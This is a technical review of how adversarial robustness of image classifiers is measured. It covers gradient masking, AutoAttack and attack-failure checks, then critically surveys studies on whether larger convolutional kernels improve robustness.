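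In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) found errors in robustness estimates large enough to reverse a ranking. They tested two defended CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, one by Atzmon and colleagues and one trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Under a variant of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss, Atzmon's network had 79.67% accuracy and the TRADES network had 55.28%. Under AutoAttack, their accuracies were 40.22% and 53.08%, respectively.

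### Multiplying every score by 200

A classifier's loss depends on the scale of its class scores, but its decisions do not. With scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)),

and the cross-entropy loss is −ln p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + the sum of p_i∇z_i over all wrong classes i.

Suppose a model has two classes and the correct class's output score is 1 higher than the other's. The correct class then has a probability of 0.731, so both terms of the gradient have a weight of 0.269. Multiplying all of the model's output scores by 200 doesn't change which score is highest for any image, so every prediction and every true perturbation distance stays the same. But the correct class now leads by 200, and the weight falls to e^(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single precision, a number format that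 networks commonly use, has no positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the weight as zero.

PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient would do no harm, but the sign of zero is zero, so a zero gradient leaves the image at its starting point and the attack fails. The attack may still work on images that the model barely gets right, because rescaling turns a lead of 0.4 into 80, and e^(−80) is large enough to store. The rescaled model's measured robust accuracy can therefore look plausible, falling somewhere between its true value and its clean accuracy.

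In gradient masking, a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though perturbations that would fool the model exist. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on Atzmon's network, where PGD was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the network's scores by up to 1,000 before running 100 steps of PGD was enough to get a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

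Gradient masking also occurs in networks without any defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained six models to tell marked from blank bubbles on ballot papers: a linear classifier, three convolutional networks and two vision transformers. PGD and two related attacks failed on the three convolutional networks, which kept some accuracy even when the attacker could change the image without limit. The attacks failed because of a numerical problem that made the gradients come out as zero. A researcher who compared the architectures using only these attacks would have overestimated the convolutional networks' robustness. Similarly, a design choice that only makes a network more confident could make it appear more robust.

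### Demanding a fixed score gap

The scale of the scores can also affect an attack that does not use the cross-entropy loss. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, κ sets how far the target label's score must exceed every other score for the attack to count as successful. When Su and colleagues raised κ from 0 to 40, the attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50, although this network is one of the most vulnerable of their 18 by perturbation distance.

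Su and colleagues explain that the range of scores differs between networks, so a gap of 40 is harder to reach on some than on others, regardless of robustness. Multiplying a network's scores by 200, which protects it from a cross-entropy attack, would make this attack easier, because a gap of 0.2 in the original scores would then be enough. Su and colleagues conclude that success rates at a large κ cannot measure robustness.

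### What AutoAttack combines

AutoAttack includes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (logits are the class scores):

DLR = −(correct class's score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 200 gives −400/800, which is also −0.5. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest score. Mahmood and colleagues had to modify the loss for their two-class ballot models, which have no third-highest score.

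The full sequence has four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

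Auto-PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the highest loss found has stopped rising. It then resumes from the best point so far. This removes one source of unequal attack strength, because the best fixed step size for ordinary PGD varied from network to network.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks. Each network except TRADES is named after the first author of its paper. The budget is 8/255 (about 0.0314) for Pang's network and 0.031 for the others.

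| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

The choice of attack changes robust accuracy by about six points on the TRADES network and by 89 on Pang's. FAB finds no adversarial examples on Xiao's network, where Square Attack is the strongest of the four. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 networks, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them.

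AutoAttack can also miss perturbations. Xiao's network computes a discontinuous function, so its gradients are little help to an attack. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it with 30 random restarts instead of one, and its robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop that runs during classification, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. A researcher who compares such a model with an ordinary one has to adapt the attack.

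### Signs that an attack is failing

Carlini and colleagues list several results that should not occur if an attack works properly:

- The success rate falls when the budget grows. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.
- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- Accuracy stays above random guessing at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget an attacker can turn any image solid grey.
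- An attack without gradients, or random noise, succeeds on images where the gradient attack fails. An attacker who knows the whole model has more information and should do better.

They recommend checking the last of these image by image, because two attacks can have the same average success rate but succeed on different images. They also suggest computing perturbations on a similar undefended model and testing whether these fool the defended one, since this doesn't require the defended model's gradients.

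A broken attack can more easily pass their test of doubling the number of steps. In the example with rescaled scores, a gradient that is zero after ten steps is still zero after a thousand, so the success rate doesn't change and the attack appears to have converged. Croce and Hein also found that the loss often levels off after a few steps of PGD, and they warn against judging an attack by its number of steps.

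*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, one of which uses the paper's new method. The gap between them stayed about the same from 1 to 200 PGD steps and across a range of budgets, which the paper takes as evidence against gradient masking. The result shows that the gap does not depend on one particular step count or budget. But if the attack's loss works poorly against one network, it may do so at every setting, so attacks with other losses and gradient-free attacks are a stronger check.

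*Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, performed well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but its robust accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under attacks that replaced those gradients with an approximation. Another, CRDR, remained robust under all of these attacks. The true gradients usually gave the strongest or nearly the strongest attack on CRDR, but the approximation sometimes worked better at a budget of 16/255, so the best attack can change with the budget even for a single model.

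### Success rates near 100% and curves over budgets

Even a perfect attack cannot rank models by success rate if it succeeds on nearly every image for all of them, as in the experiment with the ResNet-18 and the transformers. This is why Su and colleagues compared distances. Too small a budget also hides differences. At about 2/255, the two ResNet-18s just described both kept high robust accuracy, with a small gap between them.

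Testing several budgets avoids having to guess the right one. Here is an invented example:

| ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy, model E | Robust accuracy, model F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 80% | 80% |
| 2/255 | 60% | 55% |
| 4/255 | 20% | 35% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 0% |

A study that tested only at 2/255 would find E more robust, one that tested only at 4/255 would find F more robust, and one that tested only at 8/255 would find no difference. The curve shows that E resists small changes better and F resists medium ones better, which a single number cannot capture.

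The curve also shows how the perturbation distances are distributed, because robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of images whose distance is larger than that budget. The area under the whole curve is the mean distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. Carlini and colleagues point out that one run per image is enough to draw the curve if the attack searches for the smallest change. PGD needs a separate run for each budget, or a binary search on each image.

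A curve that levels off above zero is a sign that the attack is failing. But an attack can bring both models' curves to zero and still work better on one of them. It may find nearly the smallest possible change on one model and needlessly large changes on the other. The second model's curve would then be too high at small budgets, and its mean distance too large.

### Spiking networks

Some architectures need different attacks. Neurons in a spiking network send all-or-nothing pulses, which have no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute called a surrogate gradient. An attack on the trained network also needs one. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) tested seven surrogates and found that the choice greatly affected the attack's success. The worst choice varied between experiments, so researchers cannot just avoid one bad surrogate.

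*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attackers commonly reuse the surrogate gradient from training, which can make these networks look safer than they are. It tries several surrogate gradients until one succeeds. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) traces the apparent robustness of some networks to random matrices in their learning rule, and proposes a different attack to measure it more accurately. Conventional networks were still more vulnerable than spiking ones under the single-step version of that attack, so a stronger attack does not always reverse the original conclusion.

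### A quantum hybrid tested twice

Azimi and colleagues measured how much adapting the attack changed their own results. Their hybrid model combines a ResNet-18 with a simulated quantum circuit and adds random noise to each image. In their first benchmark, they attacked the hybrid's four versions and an ordinary ResNet-18 on three datasets, using eight attacks mostly at the default settings of public software. The attack success rate was lower for the hybrid than for the ordinary ResNet-18 in 94 of 96 comparisons.

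Some of those attacks were too weak. On MNIST, where the budget was 32/255, the iterative gradient attacks took ten steps of 2/255, so they could change a pixel value by at most 20/255 from their starting point. Square Attack had a different problem, because it keeps or rejects each change by comparing the model's outputs, and the hybrid's outputs vary at random even for the same image.

The second evaluation used 30 attacks on the hybrid and 11 on the ResNet-18. It tested 500 images per dataset and scored each image by the strongest attack on it. Many of the gradient attacks took 100 steps, and those on the hybrid averaged the gradient over repeated random passes. Other attacks computed perturbations on non-random copies of the hybrid and tested them on the full model. The table compares the results with those of a ten-step Auto-PGD attack from the first benchmark on the same images, and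 the hybrid figures are averages over the four hybrids.

| Dataset | Ten steps: ResNet-18 | Ten steps: hybrids | Strongest attack: ResNet-18 | Strongest attack: hybrids | Hybrids' lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.8% | 23.2% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 11.4, then 2.7 |
| OrganAMNIST | 27.2% | 35.7% | 24.4% | 28.0% | 8.5, then 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.2% | 28.6% | 15.8% | 23.0% | 8.4, then 7.2 |

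The lead shrank by about three quarters on MNIST but only slightly on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the stronger attacks also swapped the most and least robust of the four hybrids. Under the ten-step attack, the hybrid with linear circuit connections came first with 25.3% and the one without connections came last with 18.7%. Under the strongest attacks, the unconnected hybrid came first with 6.9% and the linear one last with 4.3%. The original ranking clearly cannot be trusted, but one trained network per design and 500 images are too few to show that the unconnected circuit is better.

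Using more attacks on the hybrid is justified because many of them deal with randomness or components that the ResNet-18 lacks. Both sets of attacks only need to come close to the strongest possible attack. To check this for the hybrid, eight of its 30 attacks repeated others with stronger or different optimisation, and they lowered its robust accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The audit also shows why no single loss is enough, since the DLR loss, which corrected the result for Atzmon's network, was much weaker than cross-entropy against the hybrid.

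The hybrid's remaining lead did not come from its quantum circuit. Azimi and colleagues retrained the hybrid, the ordinary ResNet-18 and a ResNet-18 with the same input noise as the hybrid, using five seeds for each. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 2/255, the hybrid's robust accuracy was 5.2 points higher than the ordinary ResNet-18's, but only 0.5 points higher than that of the ResNet-18 trained with noise (95% interval −1.8 to 2.9). At the standard budget of 8/255, all three had a robust accuracy of essentially zero.

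## Isolating one design choice: the case of kernel size

Azimi and colleagues also trained an ordinary ResNet-18 with the same input noise as their hybrid, so they could attribute most of the hybrid's lead to the noise. Studies of kernel size need similar comparison networks because widening a kernel changes several other things about a network, but few include them. Published results conflict on whether larger kernels make a network more robust. Some studies report large gains, one reports almost none, and another finds both, depending on the training method.

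### Why small kernels might favour fine patterns

Like an image, a kernel is a grid of numbers that can be written as a sum of wave patterns, and it responds most strongly to the patterns it contains. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a kernel that covers only a few pixels must contain a wide range of frequencies.

The finest pattern a row of pixels can hold alternates between +1 and −1 from one pixel to the next. A kernel that averages 3 neighbouring pixels in the row reduces this pattern to ±1/3, and one that averages 11 reduces it to ±1/11. The upper half of the frequency range contains 7.6% of the 3-pixel kernel's energy and 2.6% of the 11-pixel kernel's.

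Ortega Caro and colleagues use a version of the principle for finite grids. If S is a window of pixels and Ω a band of low frequencies, then

‖w outside S‖/‖w‖ + ‖ŵ outside Ω‖/‖w‖ ≥ C,

where w is the kernel, ŵ its spectrum and C a constant that depends only on S and Ω. If all the weights lie inside S, the first term is zero, so at least C of the spectrum must lie outside the low band. In a linear network, which has no nonlinear steps between its layers, the spectra of successive layers multiply, and the team argues that the shift towards high frequencies carries over to the network as a whole.

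However, the inequality only sets a minimum, and a large kernel can match any small one if its outer weights are zero. The inequality therefore doesn't determine whether training makes a network with wide kernels rely on smoother patterns.

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear networks with kernels from 3 to 32 pixels wide (the full image width) on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Networks with smaller kernels had a larger share of the energy in their weights at high frequencies, and the difference was larger in deeper networks. In another experiment, they hid a signal in every training and test image that identified the image's class, at low, medium or high frequencies. Such linear networks reach 35% to 41% accuracy without the signal, and much higher accuracy if they pick it up.

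| Linear network with three hidden layers | Low-frequency signal | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small kernels | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Convolutional, kernels as wide as the image | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small windows with separate weights at each position | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Only the network with small kernels made full use of the fine patterns. The network with separate weights at each position gained much less, so small windows alone were not enough.

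This is good evidence that kernel size affects what a network learns, but it does not measure robustness. Ortega Caro and colleagues also write that larger kernels reduce the high-frequency bias without reducing overall susceptibility to attack. However, the attack success rates they list are all close to 100%, so they could not have revealed a moderate difference in susceptibility.

### Five kernel sizes in a face classifier

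In *Linking convolutional kernel size to generalization bias in face analysis CNNs*, Liang, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) measured perturbation distance instead. They trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, to predict gender from photographs of faces, using first-layer kernels 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 pixels wide and training three networks for each width. Their main dataset was FairFace, whose 10,954 test images are spread roughly equally over its race and gender groups.

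Overall accuracy on FairFace stayed between 94.6% and 94.9% at all five kernel widths, so accuracy needed no further matching. On UTKFace, a second face dataset, it stayed between 92.9% and 93.7%. The group accuracies for FairFace are less trustworthy. At width 3, the seven groups average 93.7%, a point below the overall accuracy of 94.7%. The columns for black and Southeast Asian faces are also identical at four of the five widths, so one may be a copy of the other.

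Liang and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack on every network. As the kernel grew, the perturbations shifted to lower frequencies and their ℓ2 size generally increased for every race group. Black faces needed smaller perturbations than the others at every kernel size. Part of that gap could come from accuracy, because the team describes no correctness filter. If misclassified faces counted as zero distance, the listed accuracies of 89.4% for black faces and 95.0% for white faces would make the average distance about 6% smaller for black faces, even if correct answers were equally hard to overturn in both groups.

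They then fitted a regression to the distances,

distance of image i in network k = γ + β × (kernel width of network k) + error,

with a separate intercept γ and slope β for each combination of race and gender. They left out Middle Eastern faces. The slope is the average increase in distance for each extra pixel of width.

| Group | Slope, men | Slope, women |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 0.0227 | 0.0274 |
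| White | 0.0306 | 0.0254 |
| Latino | 0.0351 | 0.0269 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.0251 | 0.0189 |
| Black | 0.0589 | 0.0659 |
| Indian | 0.0748 | 0.0846 |

Increasing the kernel width from 3 to 11 would therefore add 0.18 to the distance for East Asian men and 0.60 for Indian men. Liang and colleagues conclude that kernel size has a much stronger effect for black and Indian faces.

That conclusion may rest on an error in the regression. The printed intercepts repeat both values and labels, so those for black and Indian faces are unclear. But the standard errors suggest that the lines for these two groups were fitted without intercepts. The slope's standard error is about 0.0033 for East Asian faces and 2.4 to 2.7 times smaller for black and Indian faces, although the groups are of similar size. Forcing a line through zero would cause a similar drop, because for these five widths it divides the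 standard error by √(57/8), or 2.7, where 57 is the mean of the squared widths and 8 is their variance.

It would also make the slope steeper, since the line has to rise from zero to the group's average distance. If the line for East Asian men had no intercept, its slope would be 0.0227 + 0.4251 × 7/57, or 0.0749, close to the printed slope of 0.0748 for Indian men. The slopes for black faces would then be lower than usual for lines through zero, which fits the smaller distances in the paper's plots. The claim that kernel size matters more for some races is doubtful until someone refits the regression.

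### Fifteen networks and thousands of images

Liang and colleagues present their slopes as causal effects. They include race and gender in the regression partly because they worry that image attributes could distort the slopes. However, every network classifies the same images, so kernel size cannot be correlated with any image attribute. Only differences between the networks could distort the overall slope.

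The precision of the slope also depends on the networks. The regression uses tens of thousands of distances, but they come from only 15 networks. Kernel size varies only between networks, and any peculiarity in a network's training affects all its distances. If the average distance varied between retrained networks with a standard deviation of 0.1, this alone would give the slope a standard error of 0.1/√(15 × 8), or 0.009, almost three times the printed standard error for East Asian men. If the standard deviation were 0.01, the slope's standard error from this source would be 0.0009, and the printed one would need little correction. Fitting the line to the 15 network averages would show which standard deviation is closer to the true one.

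Differences between groups are less exposed to this problem, because a network that is unusually robust on all faces shifts every group together.

The printed standard errors are therefore unreliable, but the evidence for the direction of the overall effect is still fairly convincing. Distances generally grew with kernel size on both datasets, and again on FairFace when DenseNet-121 or VGG-16 replaced ResNet-34.

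### Other networks with ordinary training

An earlier study points the same way, with a much smaller effect. Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They changed one setting at a time and trained each network until it was at least 98% accurate. They then took one typical image of each digit and used the Carlini–Wagner attack to turn it into each of the other digits. With kernels 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 pixels wide, the average distances were 2.05, 2.17, 2.21, 2.23 and 2.26. (A summary table in the paper credits smaller kernels with the larger distances, but the measurements, the text and the conclusion contradict it.)

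Burkard and Lagesse also trained 100 copies of the standard network, whose kernels are 5 pixels wide. The average distance had a standard deviation of 0.03 across the copies, so the difference between two single networks would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. The gap between widths 2 and 6 is five times that, but the gap between widths 3 and 6 is only about twice that. Most of the evidence therefore concerns kernels 2 pixels wide, and all of it comes from ten images. Frequency may not explain the result either, because Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between the perturbation spectra of their architectures on MNIST, whose images contain little useful fine detail.

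Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025) report far larger gains in *First Line of Defense*. They redesigned the first layer of ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, by widening its kernels from 3 to 15 pixels, raising the number of filters from 16 to 256 and adding max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 5 by 5 window. They tested every combination of the three changes on CIFAR-10. The table shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 1/255.

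| Other changes to the first layer | Width 3 | Width 15 | Change in robust accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3%, then 27.2% | 85.7%, then 45.5% | +18.3 |
| More filters | 91.2%, then 29.9% | 86.6%, then 40.1% | +10.2 |
| Max-pooling | 88.4%, then 45.4% | 81.0%, then 51.7% | +6.3 |
| Both | 89.7%, then 49.9% | 83.1%, then 59.9% | +10.0 |

The wider kernel raises robust accuracy in every row, but the size of the gain depends on the rest of the layer. Max-pooling alone raises robust accuracy as much as the wide kernel alone, and lowers clean accuracy by about half as much.

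The wide kernel lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 to 7.4 points, so the two networks in each row classify different sets of images correctly. This difference cannot explain the gain in the first row. Both networks must classify at least 76.9% of the images correctly, and even in the worst case for the wide kernel, its network would stay correct under attack on 47.8% of these shared images, compared with 35.4% for the narrow-kernel network. The clean accuracies still differ, so the comparison does not show whether a narrow-kernel network with 86% accuracy would be just as robust.

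With all three changes in place, a single-step attack left 59.56% robust accuracy, slightly less than the 59.98% left by PGD with 40 steps. Carlini and colleagues list this as a warning sign. AutoAttack lowered the complete design's robust accuracy to 55.14%, but it lowered the unmodified network's from 27.03% to 12.41%, so the complete design's lead grew under the stronger attack. The comparison of separate changes uses only PGD, which may have overestimated robustness more for some of the eight networks than for others.

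### The same kernels after adversarial training

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, provide the most useful evidence because they tested kernel size with and without adversarial training. They widened the kernels in every layer of ResNet-20, trained ten networks for each setting and attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used small budgets of 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm for the ordinary networks, and 8/255 and 0.5 for the adversarially trained ones. The attack success rates below are calculated from clean and robust accuracy.

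| Kernel width | Ordinary: clean | AutoAttack | Attack success | Adversarial: clean | AutoAttack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.3% | 8.5% | 90.6% | 71.8% | 36.9% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 90.1% | 17.7% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 37.5% | 49.2% |
| 7 | 89.4% | 29.1% | 67.5% | 73.9% | 37.4% | 49.3% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 39.2% | 55.6% | 73.5% | 37.5% | 49.0% |

With ordinary training, the widest kernel raises robust accuracy by almost 31 points and lowers clean accuracy by two. Differences in which examples the models classify correctly cannot explain this gain. By the same worst-case calculation, the model with the widest kernel would withstand attack on at least 37.5% of the common correct set, and the model with the narrowest on at most 10.9%. Gradient masking is also an unlikely explanation, because the trend was similar for each attack, including the gradient-free Square Attack.

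The benefit disappears at larger budgets. At 8/255, all of the ordinary networks were less accurate than random guessing, and most had nearly zero accuracy. One network can therefore need larger perturbations than another and still misclassify almost every image at the standard budget. The increased distances found by Liang and colleagues are thus consistent with the near-total attack success in the earlier study.

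After adversarial training, robust accuracy rises by only 0.6 points from width 3 to width 9. The attack success rate does not fall, so the gain comes from higher clean accuracy.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, tested many more combinations and similarly found that larger kernels did not generally improve robust accuracy. They tried kernel widths of 3, 5, 7 and 9 in each of the network's three stages, which gives 64 networks. They trained all of them adversarially and ran four attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

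Gavrikov and Keuper describe the gains in their ordinary networks as contrary to this finding. But Huang and colleagues tested only adversarially trained networks, and the two studies largely agree on those.

One result with adversarial training seems to point the other way. Suresh and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-50 on attacked ImageNet images. Under AutoAttack, the version with a redesigned first layer had 52.95% accuracy and the standard version had 1.05%. The standard version had 42.36% under a single-step attack, so it had probably learned to resist only attacks like the one-step PGD used in training, and that failure may explain most of the 52-point gap. The redesign also changed the number of filters and the pooling, not just the kernel.

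### Kernel size relative to image size

Huang and colleagues then enlarged the images to widths of 64, 96 and 128 pixels. At 128 pixels, larger kernels began to improve robustness noticeably, especially on Tiny-ImageNet. But robustness was always worse on the enlarged images than on smaller ones, so they still recommend a kernel width of 3.

This reversal makes sense if a kernel's effect depends on how much of the picture it covers. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 128 pixels makes each original pixel four pixels wide. A kernel 3 pixels wide then covers less than one original pixel, while a kernel 9 pixels wide covers a little more than two, which is roughly what a narrow kernel covered before the enlargement. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied image size, they avoided this problem by spreading out each filter's weights to cover a similar part of the picture.

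Kernel sizes are hard to compare across datasets with different image sizes. A kernel 9 pixels wide covers 28% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but 4% of a photograph 224 pixels wide.

| Study | Training, networks per setting | Images scored | Clean accuracy, narrowest to widest kernel | Attack and measure | Effect of larger kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Ordinary, 3 | FairFace and UTKFace test images, no filter described | 94.7% to 94.6% (FairFace) | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 distance | Larger distance |
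| Burkard and Lagesse | Ordinary, 1 | Ten MNIST digits | At least 98% for all | Targeted Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 distance | 10% larger distance |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ordinary, number not given | CIFAR-10 test images | 91.3% to 85.7% | PGD at 1/255, robust accuracy | +18.3 points |
| Gavrikov and Keuper | Ordinary, 10 | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 90.3% to 88.2% | AutoAttack at a small budget, robust accuracy | +30.7 points |
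| Gavrikov and Keuper | Adversarial, 10 | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 71.8% to 73.5% | AutoAttack at a large budget, robust accuracy | +0.6 points |
| Huang and colleagues | Adversarial, several | Test images from three datasets | Not matched | Four attacks at 8/255, robust accuracy | No general gain, except on enlarged images |

Training method and budget explain most of the disagreement in this table. The studies that report gains on images of normal size used ordinary training and either tested small budgets or measured perturbation distances. The frequency of the perturbations could explain why training matters so much. Ortega Caro and colleagues cite earlier work showing that perturbations against adversarially trained networks already have lower frequencies than those against ordinary ones. If adversarial training already makes a network rely less on fine patterns, a wider kernel would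 add little. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

### One change is several

A first layer with 3 input channels and 64 filters has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights if its kernels are 3 pixels wide, and 11 × 11 × 3 × 64 = 23,232 if they are 11 pixels wide. The difference is only 0.1% of the roughly 21 million weights in ResNet-34. Compute increases more. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, with the kernel moving two pixels at a time, the layer goes from 22 million multiplications to 291 million, which adds about 8% to the network's total. Widening the kernels in every layer, as Gavrikov and Keuper did, is a much bigger change, because going from width 3 to width 9 multiplies the weights in each of those layers by nine.

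Changing the kernel size also changes the padding. Networks usually add a border of zeros before each convolution so that the output grid is the same size as the input, and a kernel of width k needs a border k/2 wide, rounded down. The last layers of ResNet-20 work on 8 by 8 grids, so the border makes up 36% of the padded grid with kernels 3 pixels wide and 75% with kernels 9 pixels wide.

Gavrikov and Keuper show that padding affects robustness. In ordinary networks with 7-pixel-wide kernels, filling the border by wrapping the image around instead of using zeros lowered robust accuracy from 29.1% to 17.9%. Larger kernels helped with all four kinds of padding, so the gain does not depend on zeros. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that the kernel matters more than the border, but they cannot separate the two effects because the border grew with the kernel in every padded network, and they removed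 padding only from networks with 3-pixel kernels. Keeping the border fixed creates a different problem, because the layer's output then shrinks as the kernel grows. When Suresh and colleagues widened the first kernel of VGG-16, the output shrank from 32 by 32 to 20 by 20.

A wider kernel also lets each output value depend on a larger area of the image. Adding layers has the same effect, since three stacked layers with kernels 3 pixels wide cover the same 7 pixels as a single kernel of width 7. A researcher who credits a gain to wide kernels would have to check that an extra layer or two does not produce the same gain.

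The starting weights can also affect a comparison of kernel widths. Liang and colleagues drew them from the same distribution for every width. Each output of the first layer is a sum of 27 products at width 3 and 363 at width 11, so its variance at the start of training is about 13 times as large at width 11. ResNet-34 rescales these outputs before the next layer, which removes most of the difference, but in a network without that step, the state at the start of training would depend on kernel width.

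A designer choosing a kernel size can accept these side effects as part of the total effect. But to test whether frequency is the cause, a researcher has to vary the frequencies a kernel can respond to while holding everything else fixed.

### Equal weights or equal compute

One partial remedy is to compare networks of equal size, but size can be measured by the number of weights or the number of multiplications. In a layer with c input and c output channels on a g by g grid, a kernel of width k needs k²c² weights and k²c²g² multiplications. Residual networks usually double the channels whenever they halve the grid, so the two measures can give very different results. The table shows this for layers of WRN-28-10, a wide residual network common in robustness research.

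| Layer | Weights, width 3 | Weights, width 5 | Multiplications, width 3 | Multiplications, width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, 160 channels, 32 by 32 grid | 230,400 | 640,000 | 236 million | 655 million |
| Last stage, 640 channels, 8 by 8 grid | 3,686,400 | 10,240,000 | 236 million | 655 million |

Widening the kernel adds the same amount of compute in either stage but 16 times as many weights in the last. A study that matches networks by number of weights would therefore make little adjustment for wide early kernels, despite the compute they add.

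The choice can change how large an advantage looks. Three networks that Huang and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 are an example, though they differ in depth and number of channels, not in kernel size.

| Network | Weights | Operations per image | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 51.97% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 53.23% |
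| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 52.63% |

WRN-34-R scores 1.3 points higher than the network with about as many weights, and 0.6 points higher than the one that uses about as much compute.

Matching either measure also requires another change. To keep the number of weights constant while going from width 3 to width 9, a team would have to cut the channels to a third. The experiment would then compare few wide kernels with many narrow ones, and the results of Suresh and colleagues suggest that the number of filters has its own effect.

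Networks with the same number of weights can still differ widely in robust accuracy, as Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) found in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* when they attacked all 6,466 distinct networks in a public collection of small architectures. The way the layers were connected and the operations in them mattered, so matching the number of weights removes only one of many differences. The collection has no convolution wider than 3 pixels, so it provides limited evidence about large kernels.

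Training recipes can also be matched. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a large benchmark of architectures, aligns training settings so that differences in recipe are not mistaken for differences in design. But according to Gavrikov and Keuper's summary of its findings, no recipe suits every network. The AdamW optimiser worked better for light architectures and SGD for heavy ones. Widening every kernel makes a network heavier, so a shared recipe may favour either small or large kernels. The two-point fall in clean accuracy in Gavrikov and Keuper's ordinary networks could be a sign of this. Tuning the recipe separately for each kernel size would be a useful check.

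### Tracing vulnerability to a layer

Liang and colleagues found that widening every kernel had much the same effect on the perturbation spectra as widening only those in the first layer. This suggests that the first layer is responsible, but the later layers adapt to it during training and could also contribute.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) develops a way to assign vulnerability to individual layers. It builds on a method that treats the first few layers as a feature extractor, a function that turns an image into a list of numbers for the rest of the network. The method takes two images and measures how far both have to change before the extractor gives the same output for each. Once the outputs match, no later layer can tell the images apart, so these distances limit how robust any classifier built on those features could be.

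The older method rates an extractor as perfectly robust if it never gives two different images the same output, because later layers could in principle undo anything it did. The method therefore attributes any lack of robustness to layers that reduce the number of values. A first layer with 64 filters that keeps the size of the grid turns 3 numbers per pixel into 64, so the method would usually rate it as perfectly robust at any kernel size. Wang and Cullina follow the extractor with a random linear projection to fewer values, which gives some different images the same output and yields informative distances for such layers.

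Applying this method to networks with different first-layer kernel sizes could show whether a wide kernel makes the first layer's output harder to disturb or whether the benefit arises in later layers. The result would depend partly on the projection, which treats all directions alike, while a trained network may ignore some directions and amplify others.

### An experiment that could decide

The studies so far cannot show whether a wide kernel helps because it favours smoother patterns, covers more pixels or has more weights. Comparing four versions of the first layer would separate these explanations.

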